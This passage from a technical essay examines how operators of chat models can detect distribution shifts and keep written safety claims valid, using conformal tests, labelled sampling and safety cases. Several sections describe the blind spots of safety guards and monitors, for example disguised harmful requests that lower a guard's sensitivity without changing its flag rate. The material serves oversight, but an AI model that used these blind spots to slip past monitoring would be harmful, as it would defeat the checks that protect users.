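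In the paper's example, the input $x$ and outcome $y$ both follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. For a given $x$, the expected outcome is $0.5x$. The score is the probability density of $y$ given $x$, which is the ideal basis for predicting $y$. Now suppose the mean of $x$ rises to 20 and the mean of $y$ to 10. The expected outcome for a given $x$ is then

$$10+0.5(x-20)=0.5x,$$

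exactly as before. The variation around it is also the same, so the distribution of scores does not change. In a simulation with 10,000 pairs before the change and 10,000 after, the two groups of data were completely separate, but the test found nothing. When both means rose only to 2, the expected outcome became $1+0.5x$, and the winnings grew to more than $10^{255}$ times the original stake.

The change that the test missed is a covariate shift, since $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same, while the smaller change that it detected includes a concept shift. Solozobov cites the paper as an example of the opposite case, in which the input distribution stays the same but the relationship between inputs and outcome changes. In the construction, predictions remain valid and their intervals don't widen, so someone who only needs good predictions doesn't need an alarm. A monitor of inputs would instead raise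 one for the harmless jump to 20 and 10.

More generally, a monitor can't detect a shift that leaves the distribution of its score unchanged, and such a shift can be harmful. In the earlier example of disguised requests, the guard's flag rate stayed the same while harmful requests tripled. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests combining scores that respond to different changes. Adding a score that measures how far each pair lies from the old averages reveals the jump to 20 and 10, but the combined test may still miss other shifts.

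Valid predictions also don't guarantee that a per-traffic claim is still true. In the paper's example, the average outcome rises from 0 to 10 while every prediction remains correct. Similarly, unsafe responses more than doubled when the chat service became popular abroad, but a test of whether each language still had its old failure rate would have found no change, even with perfect labels.

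## Using a few labels to tell the shifts apart

Real traffic rarely changes in only one way. A chat service that expands abroad may face new languages, more misusers and a new law in the same month. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) describe an epidemic that makes a disease more common while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. Neither covariate shift nor label shift describes the new patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on whether a change is harmful, whatever its type.

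That is a good rule for deciding when to act, but the right response depends on the type of shift. For example, reweighting old results does not account for a new policy. An operator with some labels can treat the three shifts as parts of a mixture and measure each part.

### When the label and a few features change together

Some mixtures can be estimated even without new labels. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, define sparse joint shift, in which the label and a few features of the input change together in any way. Write $x_S$ for the features that shift and $x_O$ for the others. The assumption is

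$$p_{\text{dep}}(x_O\mid x_S,y)=p_{\text{ref}}(x_O\mid x_S,y).$$

If no features shift, this is ordinary label shift. The definition also covers covariate shifts that involve only a few features.

Suppose non-English messages rise from 10% to 20% of the chat service's traffic. Harmful requests rise from 1% to 5% of non-English messages but stay at 1% of English ones. Language is the feature that shifts, and the guard's flag is the other feature. If the guard's error rates in each language have not changed, the operator can apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to each language separately.

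| Method | Estimated unsafe responses per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| Reweighting by language alone | 30 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction on all traffic | 36 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction within each language | 118 |

The true figure is 118. The other two methods miss most of the increase because the extra harmful requests are all in the languages where the model fails most often.

Chen and colleagues prove that a sparse joint shift is identified if the distributions of the unshifted features under the different labels are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. This condition has to hold for every set of features that might have shifted, and it can fail if more than half of the features might have shifted. With only two features, as here, the operator has to know in advance that language is the one that shifted.

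Their method, SEES, reweights the reference inputs to match the new ones, using weights that depend on the label and a few features. In one experiment, a model predicted who would test positive for COVID-19. The researchers raised the positive rate from 40% to 50% among young people and from 40% to 80% among older people, which changed the model's accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated a change of 16.7 points, while a label-shift method estimated 26.3 and a covariate-shift method 1.6.

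SEES had a smaller advantage over the older methods on real differences between states and between years. The typical error of one version of SEES was 1.7 to 2.9 points across three datasets, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the older methods. On one dataset, another version did slightly worse than the label-shift method. Errors also tended to grow as more features shifted. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (Tasche, 2023) extends the identification result but points out inconsistencies in the estimation algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution.

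Sparse joint shift offers no help with a pure concept shift, so SEES would report no change after the ban on diet plans.

### Dividing a rise in failures

With labels from both the reference and the deployment traffic, an operator can calculate how much of a rise in failures comes from each source. Let $r(x)=p(u=1\mid x)$. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from this split:

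$$R_{\text{dep}}-R_{\text{ref}}=\underbrace{\sum_x\big[p_{\text{dep}}(x)-p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big]r_{\text{ref}}(x)}_{\text{change in inputs}}+\underbrace{\sum_x p_{\text{dep}}(x)\big[r_{\text{dep}}(x)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big]}_{\text{change in labelling}}.$$

Suppose the service becomes popular abroad, raising the non-English share to 40%, and also bans diet plans. Unsafe responses rise from 20 to 500 per 100,000 turns. The new languages account for 30 of the additional 480, and the ban accounts for the other 450.

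The number of failures attributed to each change can depend on the order of the calculation. If diet requests also double, unsafe responses reach 950. The formula changes the traffic first, while diet plans are still acceptable, so it attributes 30 additional failures to traffic and 900 to the ban. Applying the ban first attributes 450 to the ban and 480 to traffic. Both splits are valid because the failures on the extra diet requests required both changes.

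The formula also requires $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for inputs that may never have occurred in the reference traffic. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this by comparing the old and new labelling only on inputs that are reasonably common in both datasets. They give each input a weight proportional to

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{dep}}(x)},$$

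which is small if the input is rare in either one. A classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart supplies the weights. The method then divides the change in performance into three parts: familiar inputs that are harder than average, changed labelling on shared inputs, and poor performance on unfamiliar inputs. Failures on requests that use a new browser tool would mostly fall into the last part.

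They tested the method on models that predict employment from census data, using shifts they had constructed themselves.

| Problem with the training data | What the method pointed to | Remedy | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record of education, and a different state | Changed labelling | Add education to the inputs | 61% to 70% |
| Nobody over 25 | Unfamiliar inputs | Collect data on older people | 66% to 73% |
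| Too many people aged 25 or under | More of the loss from familiar but harder inputs | Reweight the existing data | 69% to 80% |

Like the role-play example, the education example is a concept shift caused by a missing variable.

Averages can hide a problem that affects only some users, so Singh and colleagues test whether any sufficiently large subgroup has been badly affected. When they moved a model that predicted hospital readmissions to a second hospital, its accuracy fell by 6.1% overall but by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the patients. The number of emergency visits appeared to explain both the changed inputs and the changed labelling, which led the researchers to discover that the two hospitals had extracted this figure differently. After they corrected this, changed inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

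Such tests need a lot of labelled data. In a simulation with 8,000 labelled cases from each side, the method detected a change in labelling within a subgroup only 56% of the time.

### Three labelled checks

For a chat service, three checks can separate the most important causes.

1. Relabel stored reference turns under today's standard. The inputs and responses are the same as before, so a different failure rate means that the standard has changed.
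2. Label a random sample of deployment turns under today's standard. This estimates the current per-traffic rate, whatever caused it to change.
3. Label random samples of flagged and unflagged deployment requests. This shows how many harmful requests the guard catches and how many it misses.

The table shows the results the operator would get in the running example with enough labels, assuming the guard works equally well in every language.

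| What happened | Stored turns, relabelled: unsafe per 100,000 | New turns: unsafe per 100,000 | Harmful share of new turns | Guard's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 1% | 90% |
| The service becomes popular abroad | 20 | 50 | 1% | 90% |
| Harmful requests triple | 20 | 60 | 3% | 90% |
| Harmful requests triple and users disguise them | 20 | At least 60 | 3% | 60% |
| The operator bans diet plans | 470 | 470 | 1.5% | 60.3% |

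A fall in sensitivity does not show which shift occurred, since disguised requests and the diet ban each reduce it to about 60%. Relabelling the stored turns distinguishes the two. If the ban and the growth abroad happen together, the relabelled turns give 470 and the new turns give 500, so the difference of 30 comes from the change in traffic.

The checks can also reveal a missing variable. In the role-play example, the stored and new requests look the same, but relabelling the stored turns still gives 60 violations per 100,000, while the new turns contain 150. Reviewers can find those violations only if they can verify the users' ages.

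These comparisons assume that the model has not changed. The operator can check this by running the stored inputs through the current system and labeling the new replies by the same standard.

A judge model can do some of the relabelling if it follows the written policy. *CoPE* (2025) describes a labelling model trained on the same examples paired with different policies, where the correct label depends on the policy. The researchers made about 15 to 25 versions of each original policy, so the model could not learn the correct labels by memorising the examples.

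### How many labels?

Proving that failures are rare takes far more labels than detecting a large increase. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study a standard test based on the binomial distribution. Suppose reviewers find $E$ failures in $n$ random turns. The result supports a claimed limit $\alpha$ with 95% confidence if a true rate of $\alpha$ would produce $E$ or fewer failures at most 5% of the time. With no failures, the condition is

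$$(1-\alpha)^n\le 0.05.$$

For the claim of at most 20 unsafe responses per 100,000 turns, $\alpha=0.0002$ and $n$ is about 15,000. One failure in those turns would leave the claim unproved.

Even a service that meets its claim could fail this test. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, half the limit, 15,000 turns would contain no failures only about 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the operator would need about 97,000 labelled turns and could allow up to 12 failures. In the running example the true rate is exactly at the limit, 20 per 100,000, so no sample size would give more than a 5% chance of passing.

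Priye and colleagues show how quickly the number of labelled cases needed rises as the true error rate approaches the limit. Their example requires proof that a system's error rate is at most 10% in each of 50 groups. For an 80% chance of passing, each group needs 450 labelled cases if the true rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

A large rise is much cheaper to detect. After the diet ban, the rate is 470 per 100,000, so 1,000 random turns would contain at least one failure with probability

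$$1-(1-0.0047)^{1{,}000}\approx 99\%.$$

However, at the old rate of 20 per 100,000, the same sample would contain at least one failure 18% of the time. Raising an alarm only after two failures reduces the false-alarm rate to about 2% and still detects the ban's effect 95% of the time. The same rule would detect a rise to 60 per 100,000 only 12% of the time.

To check the guard's sensitivity, reviewers mostly have to label unflagged requests, few of which are harmful. In 1,000 unflagged requests, they would find about one harmful request before any shift, three if harmful requests had tripled, and 12 if users had also begun to disguise them. Finding 12 would be enough to suggest that sensitivity has fallen.

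### Sampling where failures are likely

Stratified sampling makes rare failures cheaper to find by labelling more turns from the groups where failures are common. The operator then weights each group's failure rate by its share of traffic. For flagged and unflagged turns in the running example,

$$\hat R=0.0189\,\hat f_{\text{flagged}}+0.9811\,\hat f_{\text{unflagged}},$$

where the $\hat f$ terms are the failure rates in the two samples. Suppose the guard flags 18 of the 20 unsafe turns. A random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.2 failures on average, but a sample of 500 flagged turns would contain about five.

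Dobi and colleagues use a finer version of this method at Pinterest. They sample content with a probability that depends on its views and a model's risk score, then correct for that probability in the estimate. At the same labelling cost, samples from three policy areas contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone. The risk score affects only which items are labelled, so a poor score makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. In a simulation where the score became much less accurate, the bias stayed below 0.3% but the confidence interval widened by 63%.

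Relying too heavily on the risk score can make the estimate worse. In the simulation, moderate weighting by the score narrowed the interval by about 46%. But very strong weighting made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did, because the few low-scoring items that reviewers labeled had too much influence.

A new standard creates the same problem for the chat service. The guard does not recognise diet plans as harmful, so nearly all the new failures are in unflagged turns. If the operator labels 500 flagged and 500 unflagged turns, the unflagged sample has about a 10% chance of containing no failures, compared with 1% for a random sample of 1,000 turns. Each failure in the unflagged sample also adds 196 per 100,000 to the estimate. Keeping a sizeable random sample of all traffic alongside the targeted one is therefore sensible.

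### Monitoring labels as they arrive

An operator that checks its failure rate every day has many chances to raise a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 30 independent daily tests, at least one false alarm would occur in about 79% of months. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a sequential test that avoids this. It raises an alarm when

$$L_t>U_{\text{ref}}+\varepsilon.$$

$U_{\text{ref}}$ is an upper confidence limit for the reference failure rate, $\varepsilon$ is the increase the operator will tolerate, and $L_t$ is a lower confidence limit for the failure rate in deployment after $t$ labelled cases. $L_t$ is low enough to remain valid however often the operator checks it, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%.

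The test works for any kind of shift, including traffic that keeps changing, and it can use labels that arrive late or in batches. Harmless changes do not affect it. But the labelled turns must be representative of the traffic. Labels that come only from user complaints would give the failure rate among complaints, not across all traffic.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) also tries to identify the cause. Its main test is a weighted version of the conformal test martingales described earlier, which bet against the assumption that nothing has changed. This test weights the old cases to match the new inputs, so a mild covariate shift should not cause an alarm. A separate test monitors only the inputs.

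| Main test, with labels | Input test | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift that weighting can correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Alarm | No alarm | Concept shift |

The diagnosis is unreliable for mixed shifts. If the service becomes popular abroad and bans diet plans in the same week, both tests may raise an alarm, and WATCH would attribute the alarms to an extreme covariate shift. An alarm from the main test can also mean that the estimated weights are wrong, which is a real risk with long texts. Because the main test is conformal, it can also miss a shift that leaves its scores unchanged.

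In experiments with concept shifts on three tabular datasets, the main test raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 labelled cases, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test. Under a weaker guarantee against false alarms, the difference was much smaller, at 102 to 156 cases compared with 111 to 193. Unlike the main test, Podkopaev and Ramdas's reacts only to a harmful increase in errors.

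These delays would be much longer for rare unsafe responses. The datasets had numerical outcomes, such as medical costs, so every label provided some information. By contrast, 190 random chat turns would contain only about one unsafe response, even after the diet ban. Prinster and colleagues leave the monitoring of large general-purpose models and AI agents to future work.

Earlier versions of the paper omitted an assumption that its theory needs, which is that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. The assumption holds automatically in the setting of the experiments, so those results are unaffected. It could fail in conversations where users reword a request because the model has just refused it.

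Small concept shifts are hard to detect even with labels. In an experiment by Priye and colleagues on software that routes user requests, monitoring with 2,000 probes detected a 2.5% shift in the relationship between inputs and outcomes only 11.3% of the time.

### Disagreement and delay

All these calculations assume the labels are correct. If a reviewer wrongly marks 0.1% of safe responses as unsafe, 15,000 labels will contain about 15 false failures, and the zero-failure test is almost certain to fail. For a 95% chance of no false failures, the reviewer could make this mistake only about once in 300,000 responses. Reviewing every apparent failure a second time takes little work and removes most of these mistakes, but it does not find failures that the first reviewer missed. If reviewers miss 10% of unsafe responses, a sample with no recorded failures supports a limit of 22 per 100,000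 rather than 20.

Reviewers can also become stricter or more lenient over time, which looks like a change in the standard or the traffic. The operator can reduce this risk by mixing stored and new turns in the same batch and hiding their dates. Any change in how strict the reviewers are then affects both groups.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues check a sudden rise in violations before trusting it. They relabel the same sample and send the violations that most influence the estimate to experts. When content with many views keeps appearing as a violation, the experts decide whether the policy is ambiguous, a new threat has emerged or the labeller has made a mistake. Relabelling alone can't resolve an ambiguous policy, because careful reviewers may still disagree until someone clarifies the rule.

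If the chat service handles 100,000 turns a day, the diet ban adds 450 unsafe responses a day, or 6,300 during a two-week wait for labels. At Pinterest, language models label samples in less than 24 hours, while human reviewers take days to weeks. The faster labels are useful only if the models apply the current standard. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* lists scarce and delayed labels as an open problem even for medical prediction models, whose outcomes are usually easier to define than a safe response.

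## What each shift does to a written safety claim

When the chat service's harmful requests tripled, its per-traffic claim became false but its per-request claim stayed true. The ban on diet plans made both claims false. Whether a claim stays true therefore depends on its wording as well as on the shift. Developers commonly make four kinds of claim: a failure rate among harmful requests, a rate of unsafe responses among all turns, a guard's sensitivity and specificity, and a statement that the model complies with a policy P.

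### Four claims under three shifts

The table applies each pure shift to each claim, with figures from the running example where it supplies them.

| Claim | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2% of harmful requests get an unsafe response | Can become false (5% after growth abroad); reweighting gives the new rate | Stays true | Silently invalid (31.3% after the diet ban) |
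| At most 20 unsafe responses per 100,000 turns | Can become false (50); reweighting gives the new rate | Becomes false if harmful requests increase (60); the guard's flag rate gives the new rate | Silently invalid (470) |
| The guard has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity | Can become false; reweighting gives the new figures | Stays true | Sensitivity silently invalid (60.3%); specificity still 99% |
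| The model complies with policy P | Stays true only if the model never breaks P; otherwise there is no stated rate to update | Same as under covariate shift | Still true of the old text of P; silently invalid if P means the current policy |

Reweighting relies on the covariate shift assumptions, including the support condition, and the calculation from the flag rate relies on the label shift assumptions.

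The per-request rate is an average over harmful requests, so it changes with their mix. Under covariate shift, it becomes

$$f_{1,\text{dep}}=\frac{\sum_x p_{\text{dep}}(x)\,p(h=1,u=1\mid x)}{\sum_x p_{\text{dep}}(x)\,p(h=1\mid x)}.$$

The operator therefore needs reference cases with both labels. Cases labeled only for whether the response was unsafe are enough to update the per-traffic rate, but not this rate.

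A guard's sensitivity is also an average over harmful requests. Suppose 1% of turns are harmful requests, and the guard catches 95% of those in English and 45% of those in other languages. If a tenth of harmful requests are not in English, its overall sensitivity is 90%. If the non-English share rises to 40%, sensitivity falls to 75%, and the number of harmful requests missed per 100,000 turns rises from 100 to 250. The flag rate also falls, from 1.89% to 1.74%. An operator who applied the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates would conclude that harmful requests had fallen from 1% of turns to 0.83%, even though only the mix of languages had changed.

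Under concept shift, half of the guard claim can remain true. After the diet ban, the guard wrongly flags 985 of 98,500 harmless requests, so its specificity is still 99%. If the operator instead loosens its standard to permit 500 of the 1,000 requests it used to forbid, and the guard still flags 90% of those 500, sensitivity stays at 90% but specificity falls to about 98.6%. False flags rise from 990 to 1,440 per 100,000 turns.

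The policy claim is the hardest to assess because it can mean several things. If it means that every response complies, the 20 unsafe responses in the reference traffic already refute it. If it means that nearly all responses comply, even large changes in the rate of unsafe responses look small. Compliance is 99.98% in the reference traffic, 99.95% after growth abroad, 99.94% after harmful requests triple and 99.53% after the diet ban, all of which round to 100%.

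An absolute claim can still be true if it is based on how the system works rather than on an average. A service that can output only text cannot produce a fake nude photograph, so $p(u=1\mid x)=0$ for every input and no change in the traffic can raise the rate.

Dating the policy prevents a different error, in which a claim such as "complies with our policy" becomes false when the policy is revised, even though its wording hasn't changed. If the revision comes on July 1, "complies with the policy of June 1" stays true, and a reader can see that it is out of date.

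Mixed shifts can make more of these claims silently invalid, as when disguised wording hides a rise in harmful requests.

### Writing the assumptions into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries rely on safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers could already write rudimentary ones, but listed when and how to update them after deployment as an open research question. Based on the table of claims, part of the answer may be to update a safety case when an assumption behind one of its claims fails.

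The safety case must therefore state its assumptions. It can give the range of traffic for which the claim holds, the date of the standard, and a quantity to monitor for each assumption. If no quantity would show that an assumption had failed, the case can name an event after which the claim must be reviewed.

Consider a vague claim that the chat service might publish: "Our assistant reliably refuses harmful requests and complies with our usage policy." A version that readers could check might be:

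> In text-only chats with version 4.2 of the assistant, including its system prompt and guard, at most 150 of every 100,000 turns contain a response that breaks the usage policy of December 1, 2026. This holds while harmful requests are at most 3% of turns and at most 40% of them are in languages other than English. The claim expires on March 1, 2027.

The limit of 150 comes from the worst case that the claim allows:

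$$0.03\times(0.6\times 1\%+0.4\times 11\%)=0.0015.$$

This is 7.5 times the rate in the reference traffic, because the claim now covers both growth abroad and a tripling of harmful requests. The claim also assumes that the failure rates of 1% and 11% are exact. If the operator had estimated them from 1,000 labelled harmful requests, the 95% upper confidence bounds would be about 1.7% and 17.6%, and the claim's limit would have to rise to about 240.

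Each week, the operator can apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to the flags in each language group to estimate the number of harmful requests, then multiply that estimate by the group's failure rate. The rest of the safety case covers the assumptions behind this calculation.

| Assumption | What the operator checks | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stay within the stated share and mix of languages | Corrected flag counts for each language group, every week | Recompute the rate, and withdraw the claim if the rate is above 150 |
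| The guard's error rates have not changed | Labelled samples of flagged and unflagged requests, every month | Estimate the error rates again and repeat the calculation |
| The failure rate in each language group has not changed | A labelled random sample of turns, with extra harmful requests | Replace the 1% and 11% |
| No new kinds of input have appeared | The share of turns with a language, file type or tool missing from the reference data | Exclude those turns from the claim until reviewers have labelled a sample |
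| The answering system is the same | Version numbers of the model, system prompt and guard | Run the stored inputs through the new system |
| The policy and the facts it relies on have not changed | No measure of traffic; review after a policy revision, a new law, a product recall or new expert guidance | Relabel the affected stored turns |

The expiry date limits how long a change in the standard can go unnoticed. Suppose a change as large as the diet ban is equally likely on any day, and reviewers discover it when the claim expires. With a three-month limit, the change would go unnoticed for 45 days on average. At 100,000 turns a day, that would add about 20,000 unsafe responses. A six-month limit would double that number.

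A safety case should also state what its monitors can miss. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* lists these blind spots for seven kinds of monitor. For example, disagreement between models won't reveal a decline if all the models get worse in the same way, and rejection rates can miss gradual drift. The paper also links alarms to responses based on severity, from more manual review to a full rollback. Without such a link, an operator could keep publishing a safety claim despite repeated alarms.

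Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a similar document, the Validity Case, for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, healthcare and other services. It lists the changes that require new validation and identifies the person who can suspend use. If evidence is insufficient, they propose that the institution collect more, narrow the use or stop relying on the system. If an important assumption fails, they propose that it suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions. For the chat service, a new browser tool would make the evidence insufficient, while the diet ban would require reviewing every diet plan the model had written since the ban began.

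They also warn that a restriction recorded only in technical documentation may have little effect on how people use a system. The limit of 3% would be useless if the team that sees the flag counts had never read the safety case. The Validity Case is still a proposal, and its authors say its effectiveness needs testing.

### What published documents state

To apply a published failure rate to new traffic, a reader needs to know what traffic the developer tested, how common harmful requests are in actual use, and which standard the reviewers or judges applied, but few documents give all three.

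The most detailed official template is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the underlying duties began to apply to new models on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. The safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk". In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules. The chapter does not cover a company that only builds a chat service on someone else's model.

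Before release, signatories give the EU's AI Office a Model Report. They describe how people have used the model, how they expect people to use it, and their assumptions about that use. They also specify the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which the argument for the model's safety would fail. These conditions are close to the range stated in the rewritten claim. But the required contents do not include a base rate for harmful requests. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm, and may use words such as "moderate" to do so.

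They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its argument. The examples include a material change in the model's use, a serious incident, and developments that make earlier tests a poor guide to real use. These could cover all three shifts, provided somebody notices them.

Signatories must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are unchanged. All three can stay the same while the share of harmful requests triples or the standard changes. If either change invalidated a safety claim without the company noticing, the company would have no grounds for an update, and the model would be exempt from the routine six-month update.

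The European Commission's Code also requires monitoring after release. Its eleven examples of methods include user feedback, incident forms, bug bounties and privacy-preserving analysis of logs, but not a labelled random sample of traffic. Complaints and incident reports can reveal a new problem, but they cannot be used to test a claimed failure rate because they do not show how many turns produced the reported failures.

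OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets these rules and a similar California law. OpenAI says it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification may fail. It promises to decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. The Code's exemption is stricter because it also requires the model's propensities and affordances to be unchanged.

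The framework contains no traffic mix or base rate, partly because it defines most of its risk tiers by what a model can do, such as helping a novice create a known biological threat. Such a capability doesn't depend on how many users ask for help. But OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address harmful manipulation better than tests before release, which would make traffic and labels the main evidence for that risk. Figures for particular models may also appear in the Model Reports, which companies have to publish only in summary and only where necessary to manage systemic risk.

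In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases "an aspirational north star" for the company. Its guidelines concern training runs, not conversations with customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organises safeguards by stage, from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse in external deployment.

Some of the documents discussed in earlier sections come closer to what a reader needs. The table compares them with the two frameworks.

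| Document | Traffic | Base rate | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's Code (required contents of a Model Report) | Past and expected use, described in words | Not required | The intended behaviour, refused topics and system prompt |
| OpenAI's governance framework | None | None | Risk tiers, mostly defined by capabilities |
| OpenAI's report on sensitive conversations | Test cases chosen for their difficulty | 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Desired behaviour, on which clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time |
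| Forecasts by Williams and colleagues | Sampled ChatGPT conversations, with a list of exclusions | Already part of the sampled traffic | Fixed judge instructions for 20 categories |

System cards also vary in what they report. Anthropic gives no base rate for its election tests, but its card for Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra identify some of their traffic as internal use.

Monitoring rules in other fields have the same gap as the Code. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* explains that US banking guidance SR 11-7 requires banks to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes, which may not be known for months or years. Neither that guidance nor the AI Act's monitoring rules for high-risk systems specify how to monitor a model before those outcomes are known.

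### Does open-ended chat support probabilities at all?

Even the rewritten claim assumes that future chat traffic has a meaningful failure rate. Mukundan and colleagues doubt this for open-ended conversations. They argue that writing down a probability distribution over all possible inputs doesn't show that future inputs will follow it. What users send depends on their own choices, the model's replies, the interface and the task, and developers cannot infer the process behind future conversations from past ones alone. A benchmark average therefore doesn't guarantee future performance unless the developer can justify the assumptions that connect its tests to future use.

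They accept that stating a probability may be justified for a bounded workflow. For example, if an insurer's assistant only fills in claim forms, in two languages and with no other tools, users have few ways to give it unexpected inputs. For broader uses, they recommend narrower claims based on test scenarios and a range of plausible environments. They want regulators to require explicit limits on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions.

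Yu and colleagues recommend calling benchmark results "empirical rates" or "observed frequencies" and avoiding the word "probability", which in safety engineering includes uncertainty and changes in the environment. Yet their weighting by prevalence assumes that past traffic is informative about risk. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, only 34% state which risks they leave out.

The forecasts by Williams and colleagues are the best available evidence against the strongest form of this criticism, although they were not made in response to it. Changes in traffic between neighbouring releases never altered a rate by more than about 2.5-fold, and assuming no change did about as well as simulation. That was disappointing for the method, but it suggests that failure rates in open-ended chat are often stable enough to forecast.

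Part of the disagreement disappears once a claim specifies its period. Suppose the chat service handles 700,000 turns in a week, and reviewers label a random sample of 15,000 and find none unsafe. The operator can say with 95% confidence that at most 20 in every 100,000 of that week's turns were unsafe. This requires no theory of how users behave, because the randomness comes from the operator's own sampling, so the claim is valid even if users reworded their requests after every refusal.

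A claim about next week needs an assumption about users, so the objection applies here. The operator might allow for a 2.5-fold change and claim at most 50 per 100,000. But the 2.5 figure comes from one very large service, and a few persistent attackers could change the rate much more on a small one. The forecasting record also provides no evidence about changes in the standard, because the forecasts and the results used the same judge instructions.

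I think the forecasters are more convincing on common failures over short periods, where anyone can compare last month's forecast with what happened, while Mukundan and colleagues are more convincing on rare, severe ones. Simulation cannot measure the rarest behaviours, and if a harm has never occurred, there is no record to check a forecast against. For a request to help build a biological weapon, a developer can report which attacks its safeguards stopped in testing, and under what conditions, without giving a rate per 100,000 turns.
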